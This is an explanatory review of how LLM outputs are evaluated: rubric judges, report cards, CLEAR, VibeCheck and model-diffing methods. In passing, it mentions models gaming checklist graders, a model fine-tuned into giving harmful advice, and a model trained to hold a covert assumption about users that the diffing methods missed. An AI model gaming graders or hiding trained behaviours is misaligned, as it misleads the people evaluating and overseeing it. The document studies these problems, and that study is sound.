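*RubricBench* includes three reward models that score responses directly and three that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The direct models got between 47.1% and 50.3% of the pairs right, and the reasoning models got between 44.6% and 50.7%. The models differ in more than whether they reason first, but these results show no sign of a general advantage for doing so.

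Han and Kim provide the closest comparison with the judges held fixed. With the official HealthBench prompt, which asks for an explanation and then a verdict, the majority verdict of the five judges had a macro F1 of 0.619 against physicians. With a prompt that used the same criteria but asked only for a verdict, the macro F1 was 0.681, a paired difference of 0.062 (interval 0.035 to 0.088).

This result does not show that explanations make judges worse, because the two prompts differed in other ways and Han and Kim had not planned the comparison as a test. In two sample outputs they print from the official format, the verdict comes before the explanation, so the outputs may not have followed the order the prompt requested.

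None of these comparisons changes only the order of the score and the reasons. A proper test would give one judge the same responses and criteria three times, asking once for a score alone, once for reasons followed by a score, and once for a score followed by reasons. The results would still be hard to interpret with many current judges. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned before answering even when the prompt asked only for a score, so a "score only" condition may already include reasons that no one sees.

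Specific criteria from people seem to bring a judge's verdicts closer to human preferences. The evidence that the judge's own free-form reasons do the same is much weaker.

### Catching a wrong verdict

Reasons can still be useful if they let someone notice that a score is wrong. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether a response met the criterion of asking the user no follow-up questions. The response consisted entirely of such questions. Haiku correctly explained that the response should fail, but marked it as meeting the criterion. Anyone reading the explanation could correct the verdict. GPT-6 Luna made the same mistake but returned only a score, so Han and Kim couldn't tell whether the cause was the same.

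Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found similar contradictions when judges applied correct human rubrics. One rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that response B didn't provide it, then chose B anyway for its better explanation. Such cases help to explain why the judges' accuracy stopped at around 85% even with human rubrics.

These examples show that a reader can catch some errors, but they don't show how many. An explanation that contradicts its verdict is easy to spot, but a reader needs to know the subject to spot one that is consistent and false. The crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' study mistook an authoritative tone for accuracy, and they might well accept a judge's confident explanation too.

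Some evaluators prefer to score without a judge. Dhole and colleagues had language models translate each criterion into a Python program that anyone can inspect and that always gives the same result. The best of their nine sets of programs on each dataset got 53% of HealthBench pairs right, 91% of pairs of arguments and 75% of pairs from the general dataset. Inspection also revealed mistakes, such as a program with a stated maximum of 20 points whose parts added up to 19. But a program can only check features of the text, such as keywords or the presence of a table. Dhole and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to trigger those checks without improving its answers.

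### Learning what to fix

A developer who knows only that a response scored 20% has to guess what to change and then measure again. A list of failed criteria shows the developer what to fix, and several studies have tested whether acting on such lists improves responses.

Zhang, Li and colleagues gave models RubricsTree's criteria as instructions, or as feedback for revising an answer. HealthBench scores for the Gemini and GPT-5.4 families rose by 18.6% to 66.4% relative to their starting scores. Using the criteria as a reward in training raised the scores of Qwen models by up to 66.7%. A relative gain of that size would raise a score from 30% to 50%.

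*ClinAlign* (2026) compared rubrics from different sources as training material. On one of its two HealthBench measures, a model that began at 40.6% reached 46.9% after training on rubrics drafted by a language model, and 51.0% after training on versions revised by physicians. On the other, harder measure, the model began at 5.2% and the two results were closer, at 21.2% and 22.9%. The highest scores, 52.9% and 27.2%, came from training on a larger set of questions with rubrics derived from general health principles, so more material could substitute for physicians' revisions.

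So reasons help developers raise scores, and better reasons seem to help more. It is still uncertain how much the responses improve for a reader. HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, and a model that has learned to satisfy one checklist may do well on another by covering every likely item, whether or not the user needs it. The length adjustment in HealthBench Professional should discourage some of this. A more direct test would be to have physicians compare responses from before and after training without seeing the checklist.

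Suggestions for single responses are less dependable. TIGERScore proposes a correction for each error it lists, and experts rated the corrections in each report from 1 to 5. Of the 350 reports, 43% received a 4 or 5, and 16% received a 1. A developer who followed every suggestion would introduce some new errors. Even a sound correction applies to only one answer to one prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model makes the same mistake elsewhere.

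## Summarising one model's strengths and faults in words

Someone choosing or improving a model needs a statement about its responses in general, such as "gets the main mechanism right but often adds false details". To write one, an evaluator has to read many responses and pick out the strengths and faults that recur. The summary is also a prediction about responses the evaluator hasn't read, so researchers can test it on held-out data, meaning prompts and responses that nobody used to write it.

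Advocates argue that such a summary tells a user more than a rank does. *Evalet* (2025), which presents a method for exploring models' outputs, observes that users have started to compare models by their behaviour because benchmark scores have become high and similar. A rank can also hide a weakness that matters to a particular user. *MADE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models on 301 combinations of language and task, and the overall winner was not the best choice on 12% of them. For example, Qwen3-8B scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics in several languages (79.6% against 68.2%), but lower in Swahili (42.4% against 55.2%). Chance probably explains some of these reversals.

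Two models can also get similar scores while making different kinds of errors, which the scores alone don't show. On Chinese prompts about cultural conflicts, a large Qwen3 model scored 94.3% and a large Llama 3.1 model scored 95.3%. About a third of Qwen3's errors came from refusing to choose between the two options, while most of Llama's came from accepting a stereotype in the question. The error percentages are consistent with 6 of 17 errors for Qwen3 and 11 of 14 for Llama, so the contrast rests on very few cases.

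### Grouping test items by skill

The simplest way to describe a model is to split a benchmark into skills and score the model on each. In QualEval, a language model reads the test items and proposes a fixed number of skills, such as 20, and a program assigns the items to them. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges the skills in a tree instead. A language model names the skill each item requires, a clustering program repeatedly divides the items into smaller groups, and the language model describes each group. A statistical test then picks out groups where accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of items on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry.

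Developers can act on such a profile. Training on extra examples aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found raised accuracy on this benchmark 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematics examples. However, both methods group the test items rather than the responses, so they can show that a model is weak at trigonometry but not that it pads its explanations.

Some of the weaknesses may also be due to chance in which items were sampled. In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 items from each of four benchmarks. They used half to find groups of items where each model was weak, and the other half to check whether the groups kept the same order of severity. On MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation between the halves ranged from 0.10 to 0.80 for EvalTree and from 0.02 to 0.33 for QualEval.

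Their own method reached 0.80 to 0.94. A language model proposes several ways to split the items, and a program prioritises splits that make each model's scores more uniform within a group and increase the differences between models' scores. The comparison comes from a rival method's developers. Across the four benchmarks, many of the correlations are exactly 0.80 or 1.00, which is typical when there are only four or five groups to rank.

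Small groups of questions can also exaggerate differences. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 86.2% and 85.2% on MMLU-Pro, but 81.0% and 61.9% on questions about anatomical structure. The anatomy scores match 17 and 13 correct answers out of 21. If there were only 21 anatomy questions, the models' scores differed by just four correct answers. Chen and colleagues highlighted this difference because it was the largest. They have not tested the method on open-ended responses.

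### Report Cards

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Report Cards*, replace the scores with prose. A card describes how one model performs on one topic, such as school physics. To write it, an evaluator (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the experiments) works through 40 questions in five batches:

1. It reads eight questions, the model's answers and any reference answers.
2. It drafts a summary under several headings, such as "Newton's laws", and can add up to three new headings.
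3. It appends the draft to the previous one, or merges the two if the result would be too long.

A card can have at most 12 headings and 768 words. The physics card for Llama 3 70B describes a solid grasp of force and acceleration, but mistakes in identifying action-reaction pairs. When the evaluator read everything at once instead of working in batches, the cards were more general and did worse on most topics.

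Yang and colleagues tested three properties of the cards. To measure whether a card describes its own model specifically, they gave another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, the cards of two models and both models' unlabelled answers to three new questions, and had it match the answers to the cards. Random guessing would be right half the time.

They compared the cards with two baselines. One replaced each card with a few of the model's raw answers, usually four. The other used only which model had the higher score on the topic. It assigned that model the set with more correct answers, and guessed if the sets tied. The table shows the share of correct matches across nine models, with 8,640 trials per topic.

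| Topic | Cards | Raw answers | Stronger model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| School physics | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| School chemistry | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| College mathematics | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Machine learning | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| School biology | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| School world history | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Risk: agreeing to harmful changes | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
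| Risk: short-sighted rewards | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Chinese grammar | 0.78 | 0.82 | – |

On the seven academic subjects, the cards beat the simple rule about the stronger model by less than two percentage points on average, and never by more than three. Several hundred words about each model therefore added little to knowing which one was better. But the rule had one advantage, because it used quiz scores based on the answer key, while the guesser apparently had to judge the answers itself.

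The cards did far better than the rule on the risk questions, which ask, for instance, whether a model would consent to becoming less honest. The raw answers did even better on these questions, but they contained recognisable phrases, such as "As an AI language model", which the cards were meant to leave out. Yang and colleagues then cut these risk answers down to the chosen option and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase the answers on academic subjects. After these changes, the cards gave the best results.

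This suggests that the cards describe more than phrasing. Style is still part of the quality of a detailed response, though, so a card that leaves out a model's habit of padding is missing something that readers of the model's responses will notice.

The result also depends on which model reads the card. In a smaller experiment on four subjects, Llama 3 8B matched correctly 43% to 49% of the time, while Llama 3.1 405B did so 70% to 84% of the time. No people took this test, so it doesn't show how well a human could use a card to recognise a model's work.

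### Ratings from cards and ratings from people

Yang and colleagues next tested whether the cards convey how good each model is. GPT-4o mini read the cards of two models at a time and picked the better "student", and these choices gave each of 17 models an Elo rating. A second set of ratings came from the models' answers, with a model winning whenever it was right and its opponent wrong. Yang and colleagues compared the two sets using R², the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. The card ratings matched the answer ratings more closely than Chatbot Arena ratings or ratings based on a few raw answers did.

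They call this property faithfulness, but the test doesn't check individual statements in a card. A card that said only "answers 85% of the questions correctly" would do very well without describing how the model works. Faithfulness is a stricter standard for an explanation of a score, which must name what actually produced the score.

For the third property, 18 volunteers gave 230 ratings of how clear, relevant and informative the cards were. The average for each quality was above 4 out of 5. Each volunteer saw a question, a model's answer and an excerpt from the card. A language model had chosen the excerpt to suit the question, which probably raised the relevance scores.

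One question was how many ways there are to choose three playing cards of different suits. Llama 3 8B answered 13 × 12 × 11 = 1,716, but the correct number is 4 × 13³ = 8,788. Its report card mentions "significant misunderstandings in applying combinatorial principles", which fits this error but would also fit almost any other counting mistake. A volunteer who sees one answer also can't tell whether the model usually struggles with such problems. Giving some volunteers a card for the wrong model would have shown whether they could tell a specific description from a vague one.

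Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions. The evaluator could often read the models' reasoning, but the ratings from answers depended only on whether the final choice was correct. Yang and colleagues thus validated their summaries largely against short-form scores, which the summaries were supposed to improve on. The one open-ended task was correcting Chinese sentences, and raw answers did better than summaries there. None of the tests covered detailed responses in which selection, order and clarity matter.

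### CLEAR

*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025), a tool IBM Research released in July 2025, counts how often each fault occurs, which a report card doesn't do. An LLM judge first critiques and scores each response, normally without a reference answer. A language model then shortens the critiques of imperfect responses, looks for recurring issues in up to 150 of those critiques, and merges duplicates to produce a list of 3 to 15 issues. Finally, it matches each critique to the issues on the list, and a program counts the matches. A developer can click on an issue to read the responses behind it.

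Yehudai and colleagues ran CLEAR on answers that Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-4 gave to technical support questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the five most frequent issues for each model. A response can have several issues.

| Mixtral 8x7B | Share of responses | Phi-4 | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits necessary details or steps | 36.3% | Lacks completeness and necessary details | 10.9% |
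| Lacks specificity and completeness | 31.2% | Lacks context-specific information | 9.9% |
| Omits relevant links or references | 9.2% | Lacks specificity in technical details | 6.0% |
| Inaccurate or irrelevant information | 8.6% | Doesn't mention unsupported features or limitations | 5.1% |
| No actionable insights or solutions | 8.3% | Inaccurate or fabricated information | 2.6% |
| **Any issue** | **48.1%** | **Any issue** | **23.4%** |

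The judge found fault with about twice as many of Mixtral's responses as of Phi-4's, which agrees with Phi-4's higher rating on Chatbot Arena (1257 against 1194). Most of the faults listed for Mixtral were omissions rather than false statements, so a developer could start with those.

The separate counts are harder to interpret. Mixtral's two most common issues sound almost the same, and because only 48.1% of responses had any issue, at least 19.4% must have had both. CLEAR may be counting one fault under two names. Comparing the lists of two models is riskier still, because CLEAR builds each list separately. Missing links appear only in Mixtral's list, but Phi-4 may have left out links too, and CLEAR may have counted this under "lacks completeness". CLEAR can also check responses against a predefined list of issues, which would allow a fairer comparison.

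The wording of the judge's instructions mattered even more. With a prompt written for this type of task, GPT-4o found issues in 81.5% of the same Mixtral responses, up from 48.1%. That 33-point increase is larger than the difference between Mixtral and Phi-4. Two other ways of grouping the critiques gave 91.7% and 95.5%. A claim like "half of this model's answers have a fault" therefore means little without the exact settings. Comparing two models under the same settings is safer, though a different prompt could still change the gap between them.

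### What CLEAR's users thought

Twelve AI practitioners and researchers tried the tool and answered a questionnaire on a five-point scale. They gave it 4.33 for its potential to reveal issues they would have missed, and 4.25 for both saving time and improving on their current methods. Trust was lower, at 3.83. Some found the issues vague or couldn't tell which ones were most serious.

These are opinions after a short trial. Yehudai and colleagues didn't measure whether people using CLEAR found more real faults than people reading responses by hand, or whether acting on the list improved a model. They also didn't report how often the critiques were correct. One of their datasets consists of school mathematics problems with known answers, so they could have checked whether the responses the judge criticised were wrong. They acknowledge that CLEAR finds recurring errors but not their causes.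 Frequent factual errors, for example, might come from gaps in the model's knowledge, irrelevant search results or poor reasoning.

### Do the issues match what people find?

*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing evidence. Their method resembles CLEAR, and they compared its output with their own notes on 297 faulty responses from 12 datasets. GPT-4o named the same main issue as the human annotator in 66.3% of cases, according to another language model that compared the two descriptions. The rate ranged from 94.1% for interpreting pizza orders to 19.0% for questions from a lifestyle forum. GPT-4o's task was easier than that of CLEAR's judge, because every response had already failed an automatic test and the reference answer was available.

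Some of the mismatches would mislead a developer. In one case, a response failed because it gave a name in English when the reference answer was in Russian. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra information in the response, but extra text can't prevent a program from finding a phrase. In another case, the system cut off a response at the length limit, and GPT-4o described the result as an incomplete overview. That was true, but it might lead a developer to retrain the model instead of raising the limit.

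Chirkova and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's grouping of the issues with the annotators', using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on artificial data with known groups but only 0.14 on the real failures. Some disagreement is natural, since people can reasonably sort faults in different ways, and the researchers don't report how well two annotators would have agreed. But the counts in a summary depend on the grouping. If "incomplete" covers 30% of responses, splitting it into "missing steps" and "missing references" could move another fault to the top of the list.

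CLEAR's developers carried out a similar check on its successor, *Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026), which summarises the faults of AI agents, systems that complete tasks over many steps. They compared the issues it found with human labels for 117 agent runs. With GPT-5 as the judge, it scored 0.497 on micro F1, which pools all error types so that common ones count most. A baseline that always named the four most common errors would have scored 0.459, and a smaller judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.427. When every error type counted equally, GPT-5 scored 0.459 and the baseline 0.199, so GPT-5's main advantage was in finding rarer faults. All the scores for the two judges include partial matches between an issue and a human label.

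The two judges also described the same runs differently. The issues gpt-oss-120b listed were short and general, and often concerned inefficiency, such as redundant searches. GPT-5's were longer and more often mentioned faulty logic or a failure to verify results. But most of the issues were the same for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet when they ran the same agent on the same tasks. A summary of a model's faults may therefore reflect the judge and the tasks as much as the model.

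Liu and colleagues found that general-purpose AI agents given 8.66 million benchmark records wrote reports that read well but had little support in the data. Their system, MADE, writes reports from the same records, but splits the work among several agents and requires every figure to come from a recorded calculation. An LLM judge rated its reports 3.83 points higher than those of the best competing system for grounding in evidence, but only 0.68 points higher for readability.

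Language experts who didn't know which system had written each report preferred MADE's in 87.9% of comparisons. Both the experts and the judge had a sheet of verified figures to check the reports against. A user with only the report would find it much harder to tell a well-supported summary from one that merely reads well.

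## Finding differences between two models' responses

CLEAR's separate lists of issues make it hard to compare two models. An evaluator can instead read both models' responses to the same prompt side by side and note how they differ. One pair is not enough, because a model's output varies from run to run even on the same prompt. *What's the Difference?* (2025) points out that distinguishing systematic differences from this random variation requires a large number of outputs. Several methods therefore use language models to read hundreds of pairs and summarise the recurring differences.

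One way to find differences is to group the reasons an LLM judge gives for its verdicts. In *LLM Comparator*, Kahng, Tenney and colleagues (2024) describe a tool they built after talking with more than 20 engineers and researchers at Google, who wanted to know, for example, why a new model had a win rate of 54%. The judge compares each pair of responses several times, with the order reversed in half the runs, and gives a reason each time. A second language model condenses the reasons on the winning side into short points. It then suggests three to five group names, such as "is more detailed", based on a sample of the points from all prompts. A program assigns each point to the names closest to it in meaning and returns the leftover points to the model for more names, until there are ten groups. The tool then shows how often each model won for each kind of reason.

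These counts leave out the qualities of losing responses, so if model B is always more concise but usually loses, "is more concise" will rarely appear. The judge's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its verdicts. Users can check some of the reasons against the responses by counting words, for example, or searching for "I'm sorry". In a survey, 20 of 24 users said the tool helped them tell two models apart with confidence, but Kahng and colleagues did not test whether the differences those users saw were real.

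### VibeCheck

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, look for differences in the responses themselves and then measure them. They call a model's recognisable traits its "vibes". Each trait is a scale with two described ends, such as formal to friendly. The method has four steps:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads about 20 prompts with both models' responses, a few at a time, and lists traits on which the responses differ. It then merges similar traits and keeps up to ten.
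2. **Score.** Two cheaper judges, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, compare the responses to a larger set of prompts on each trait. A pair scores 1 if model A's response is higher on the scale, −1 if model B's is higher, and 0 if they are equal or the trait doesn't apply. A judge that changes its mind when the order is reversed also counts as 0.
3. **Filter.** The program drops a trait if the two judges' agreement (Cohen's kappa) is below 0.2, or if the trait barely separates the models.
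4. **Repeat.** A classifier uses the remaining traits to guess which model wrote which response. GPT-4o reads the pairs the classifier got wrong and proposes new traits.

On the scale from formal to friendly, the padded salt answer would probably score higher than the clear one because of its greeting.

The separability score measures how well a trait separates the models. It is the average of the trait's scores over all pairs:

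separability = (pairs where A is higher − pairs where B is higher) / all pairs.

If A is friendlier in 50 of 100 pairs, B is friendlier in 20 and the other 30 are ties, the score is 0.30. VibeCheck drops traits that score between -0.05 and 0.05. That threshold is low for a small sample, such as the 346 pairs on which Dunlap and colleagues filtered traits for science and coding questions. If the judges see a difference in half of those pairs, a trait on which the models don't really differ will pass by chance almost one time in five.

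Two further measures apply to the whole set of traits, and both use held-out pairs. Model-matching accuracy is how often a classifier that sees only the trait scores correctly says which model wrote which response. Preference-prediction accuracy is how often a similar classifier picks the response that the voter preferred. The second classifier estimates

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁v₁ + … + bₖvₖ)),

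where v₁ to vₖ are the pair's scores on the k traits and the b values are weights fitted to earlier votes. A positive weight means that voters tended to prefer the response with more of that trait.

### Why did people like Llama 3?

When Meta released Llama 3 70B in April 2024, voters on Chatbot Arena liked it about as much as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although it did worse on benchmarks such as MMLU. Dunlap and colleagues used VibeCheck to look for the reason. For comparison, they had GPT-4o list ten common traits without seeing any responses. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs after one round of VibeCheck. The last row gives the accuracy of always choosing whichever side won more often.

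| Method | Model matching, all prompts | Preference, all prompts | Preference, science and coding | Preference, writing and chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck, one round | 68.7% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 60.6% |
| Ready-made list | 72.1% | 61.1% | 58.4% | 59.5% |
| Always choosing the more frequent winner | – | 50% | 56% | 57% |

After three rounds, VibeCheck's model-matching accuracy had risen to about 80%, well above that of the ready-made list, but its preference-prediction accuracy was still about 60%, no better than the list's. The extra rounds found traits that helped identify Llama's responses but didn't help explain why they were preferred. This is partly by design, because each new round starts from the pairs that the model-matching classifier got wrong.

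The traits predicted people's choices on 839 held-out pairs with 60% accuracy, which is clearly better than chance. Llama's responses were friendlier and funnier, used more bold and italic text, and commented less on ethics. Across all prompts, voters tended to prefer responses with more humour, more formatting and less commentary on ethics. But on science and coding questions, humour and emotional language counted against a response, and logical rigour mattered most. For those questions, the traits predicted votes barely better than always choosing Llama's opponent would have.

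Dunlap and colleagues believe these traits can explain part of Llama's popularity, but they acknowledge that a trait can correlate with voters' preferences without causing them. For example, an accurate response may seem more engaging because it is clear. Voters might then be rewarding accuracy even though the classifier attributes their preference to engagement.

### Two correct solutions

The same difficulty appears in mathematics, where Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Llama 3 405B. They kept only problems that both models had solved, so a test with predefined answers would have given the models equal scores. But two LLM judges preferred GPT-4o's solution 76% of the time, not counting ties. One judge was GPT-4o itself, and Xian and colleagues found that this model tends to favour its own answers.

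VibeCheck found that Llama typically explains its math solutions more than GPT-4o, which relies more on notation. For example, when asked for the difference between 2(6) + 4(3) and 8(3 + 3), GPT-4o worked out each expression in a line of symbols, while Llama put each step under its own heading and explained the order of operations in full sentences. VibeCheck identified the models with 97% accuracy from five traits. The judges tended to prefer formal solutions with more notation and less explanation.

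The traits predicted the judges' preferences with 73% accuracy, which sounds impressive until one compares it with the win rate. A classifier could use the traits only to recognise GPT-4o, then choose it every time. If m is the model-matching accuracy and w is the favourite's win rate, this strategy should be right in a share

mw + (1 − m)(1 − w)

of pairs, provided that recognition errors are unrelated to preference. For the maths solutions that is 0.97 × 0.76 + 0.03 × 0.24, or about 74%. The last column of the table gives the result for each of VibeCheck's main comparisons.

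| Task | Model matching | Preference prediction | Recognising the favourite and always choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 80% | about 60% | 50% |
| News summaries | 71% | 61% | 59% |
| Correct maths solutions | 97% | 73% | 74% |
| Image captions | 99% | 89% | 79% |

The traits are clearly more informative about preferences than the model's identity in only two cases, Chatbot Arena and the image captions. People voted on Chatbot Arena, and LLM judges supplied the other preferences.

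GPT-4o's maths solutions were nearly always shorter, more formal and less divided by headings, so a developer can't tell from the preference data which of these features the judges rewarded, or whether they rewarded something else that GPT-4o does. Finding out requires a causal test, which changes one feature while leaving the others alone.

### What the traits left out

Dunlap and colleagues tested VibeCheck against an earlier study in which 200 human annotators compared answers by people with answers by GPT-3.5. VibeCheck found most of the same differences. GPT-3.5 was more formal, more detailed and less emotional, while people cited more sources and told more personal stories. They report that VibeCheck missed the annotators' findings that GPT-3.5 sometimes fabricates facts and that it sticks strictly to the question while people digress. The second omission is debatable because VibeCheck's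 full list of traits includes one about focusing strictly on the topic.

Missing the fabrications is much more serious for anyone choosing a model, though the judges would have had trouble scoring such a trait. For example, one question was which way the parabola x = ay² opens when a is negative. GPT-4 correctly answered left and Llama answered down, but GPT-4o mini rated Llama's response more technically accurate.

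A classifier can identify which model wrote a response without assessing the response's quality. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that was 97.1% accurate at identifying which of five chatbots had written a text, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each response barely reduced its accuracy, even though the shuffled responses would be useless to a reader. A list of traits can therefore distinguish two models very well and still leave out whatever makes people prefer one of them.

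In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyse preference data to find which features the data can measure preferences about, without choosing the features in advance.

### Testing a statement on new prompts

A described difference should at least show up on held-out prompts. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, test this for statements of the form "model A does X more than model B". They find the differences on 1,000 real chatbot prompts from the WildChat collection and test them on 500 others. For each held-out prompt, an LLM judge sees the description of X and both responses, but not which model is supposed to do X more. The judge picks the response that fits the description better or answers that neither does.

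Two numbers summarise the verdicts:

- Frequency, f, is the share of prompts on which the judge picks either response.
- Accuracy, a, is the share of those picks that match the direction in the statement.

Earlier work often combined the two by subtracting the share of wrong picks from the share of right ones:

fa − f(1 − a) = f(2a − 1).

Kempf and colleagues object that this confuses how common a difference is with how reliable it is. For example, in one experiment they compared a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with a version that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on other topics too. The table shows three of the statements about the trained version, plus an invented one for comparison.

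| Statement | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter responses | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.730 |
| Often states false or unsupported information | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.167 |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.034 |
| Invented statement that always applies | 100% | 51.7% | 0.034 |

The statement about harmful advice applied to 17 of the 500 prompts, and the judge picked the trained model every time. The invented statement applies to every prompt but is hardly better than chance. Both get a combined score of 0.034. A developer would want to know about the harmful advice even though it is rare, but could ignore the invented statement.

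VibeCheck's separability score also subtracts one model's share of pairs from the other's. With its cut-off of 0.05, VibeCheck would have discarded the statement about harmful advice. Lowering the cut-off would let more traits pass by chance, so it is better to report frequency and accuracy separately.

Accuracy on a rare behaviour is still uncertain, since even with 17 correct picks out of 17, the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%. A slight change in wording can also greatly change how often a statement applies. Another statement about the same model, covering advice that is harmful, counter-intuitive or against common best practice, applied to 17.2% of prompts and had an accuracy of 96.5%.

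### Reading responses with a sparse autoencoder

That broader statement came from a different method. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) feed both models' responses to a third model, the "reader", and record its internal activity as a long list of numbers for each piece of text. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the list as a combination of a few features from a much larger set, in this case 65,536. It is trained to reconstruct the original numbers while keeping most features at zero. As a result, many features tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs.

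A program then counts how many of each model's responses contain each feature and selects the features whose counts differ most between the models. A language model names each selected feature by comparing text that contains it with text that doesn't, and turns the names into statements. Jiang and colleagues found that Grok 4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than the nine other models they compared it with. One riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left "the basket". Grok 4 noted that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket and worked through several possible meanings.

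Jiang and colleagues reported that this method found larger differences than two methods that used only language models, and that those methods cost two to eight times as much. But their main measure of size was a difference in frequency, which has the weakness Kempf and colleagues describe. Kempf and colleagues built a stronger method from language models alone, in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two responses to each prompt.
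2. A program groups the differences by meaning, ignoring which model each one favours.
3. Gemini turns each group into a statement.
4. The program names the model that most of the differences in the group point to, and drops the group if that majority is below 65%.

They also adapted Jiang and colleagues' method, for instance by showing the reader the prompt as well as the response. "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend.

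In three comparisons, the sparse autoencoder and the language models did about equally well on the frequency, accuracy and interest of their statements. Three LLM judges rated the interest of each statement from 1 to 5, and the averages were all below 3. The clearest difference was in abstraction, as the sparse autoencoder often picked out particular words or symbols while the language models described behaviour. For example, only the language models reported that the Qwen model's responses had become much shorter. The average response had fallen from 496 tokens (words or parts of words) to 68.

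*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, warns that some related methods, which compare two models' own internal activity, wrongly identify features as unique to one model when the other only represents them differently. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by using one reader for both models' responses, but the reader may still lack a feature for something important.

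### Two versions of Gemini

Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Both methods showed that the preview used more headings, lists and tables, while the stable version wrote in a more conversational, narrative style. These changes were previously undocumented.

The methods phrased the same finding about tables very differently. The language models described the preview as using tables to organise information. The sparse autoencoder's statement was that the preview used more pipe and hyphen characters, which mark out a table in plain text. Anyone can check either statement without a judge. A simple text search found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. The share with formatted equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

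Most other statements were less reliable. Average accuracy was above 87% for both methods in the comparisons involving specially trained models, but for the two Gemini versions it was 63% with language models and 72% with the sparse autoencoder. Two versions of a commercial model probably differ in subtler ways than a small model before and after training on bad advice.

Even the reliable statements don't show which version is better. A table, for example, may help someone comparing five phones but annoy someone who asked for a story. Kempf and colleagues didn't collect readers' judgments in this experiment, so it can't show whether tables affect preference.

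### A difference that neither method found

In the remaining experiment, Kempf and colleagues knew what the methods ought to find. Other researchers had trained Gemma 2 9B to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption. Both found that the trained model wrote shorter, less detailed responses and sometimes repeated itself, which were real differences but side effects of the training.

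Kempf and colleagues first confirmed that the training had worked, since questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" brought out the assumption that the user was female. They then found that only 57 of their own 1,000 prompts seemed at all likely to reveal it. They collected 200 responses to each of those 57 from both the original and the trained model. Fewer than 7% of either model's responses assumed a female user, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave a similar result.

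The judge also added noise. For example, two responses about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge marked only one as assuming a female user.

The methods failed mainly because few prompts were ones where the behaviour could appear. Prompts about clothes or safety would make the assumption easier to detect, but an evaluator would have to suspect it before knowing to choose them. A short list of differences is therefore weak evidence that two models are otherwise alike. Frequency and accuracy don't help, since they apply only to differences that a method has already found.

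### Guarding against lucky findings

When an evaluator tests many statements, some false ones will pass by luck. If the evaluator tests 135 false statements and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, about seven will pass. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, criticise VibeCheck and Report Cards for lacking rigorous statistical checks. Their method compares a model before and after a change.

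The method first divides the prompts into groups by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes one statement about how the two models differ. A second language model receives that statement and a single held-out response, but not the name of the model that wrote the response. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the response fits the statement's description of one model rather than the other. A statistical test then checks whether the scores separate the two models. A correction for the number of tests keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted statements to about 5%.

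Pope and colleagues tested whether the method could find a known difference by instructing a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personalities and comparing it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one accepted statement described the right personality, even though the researchers excluded prompts about that personality. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced a matching statement.

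They also tested a Llama 2 model that developers had modified to forget about Harry Potter, where they expected little change. On prompts about personality and values, the method tested 135 statements and accepted none. On prompts that asked the model to complete factual text, mostly about people and other named subjects, it accepted about 10 of 50. The modified model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or made factual errors, but the difference was slight.

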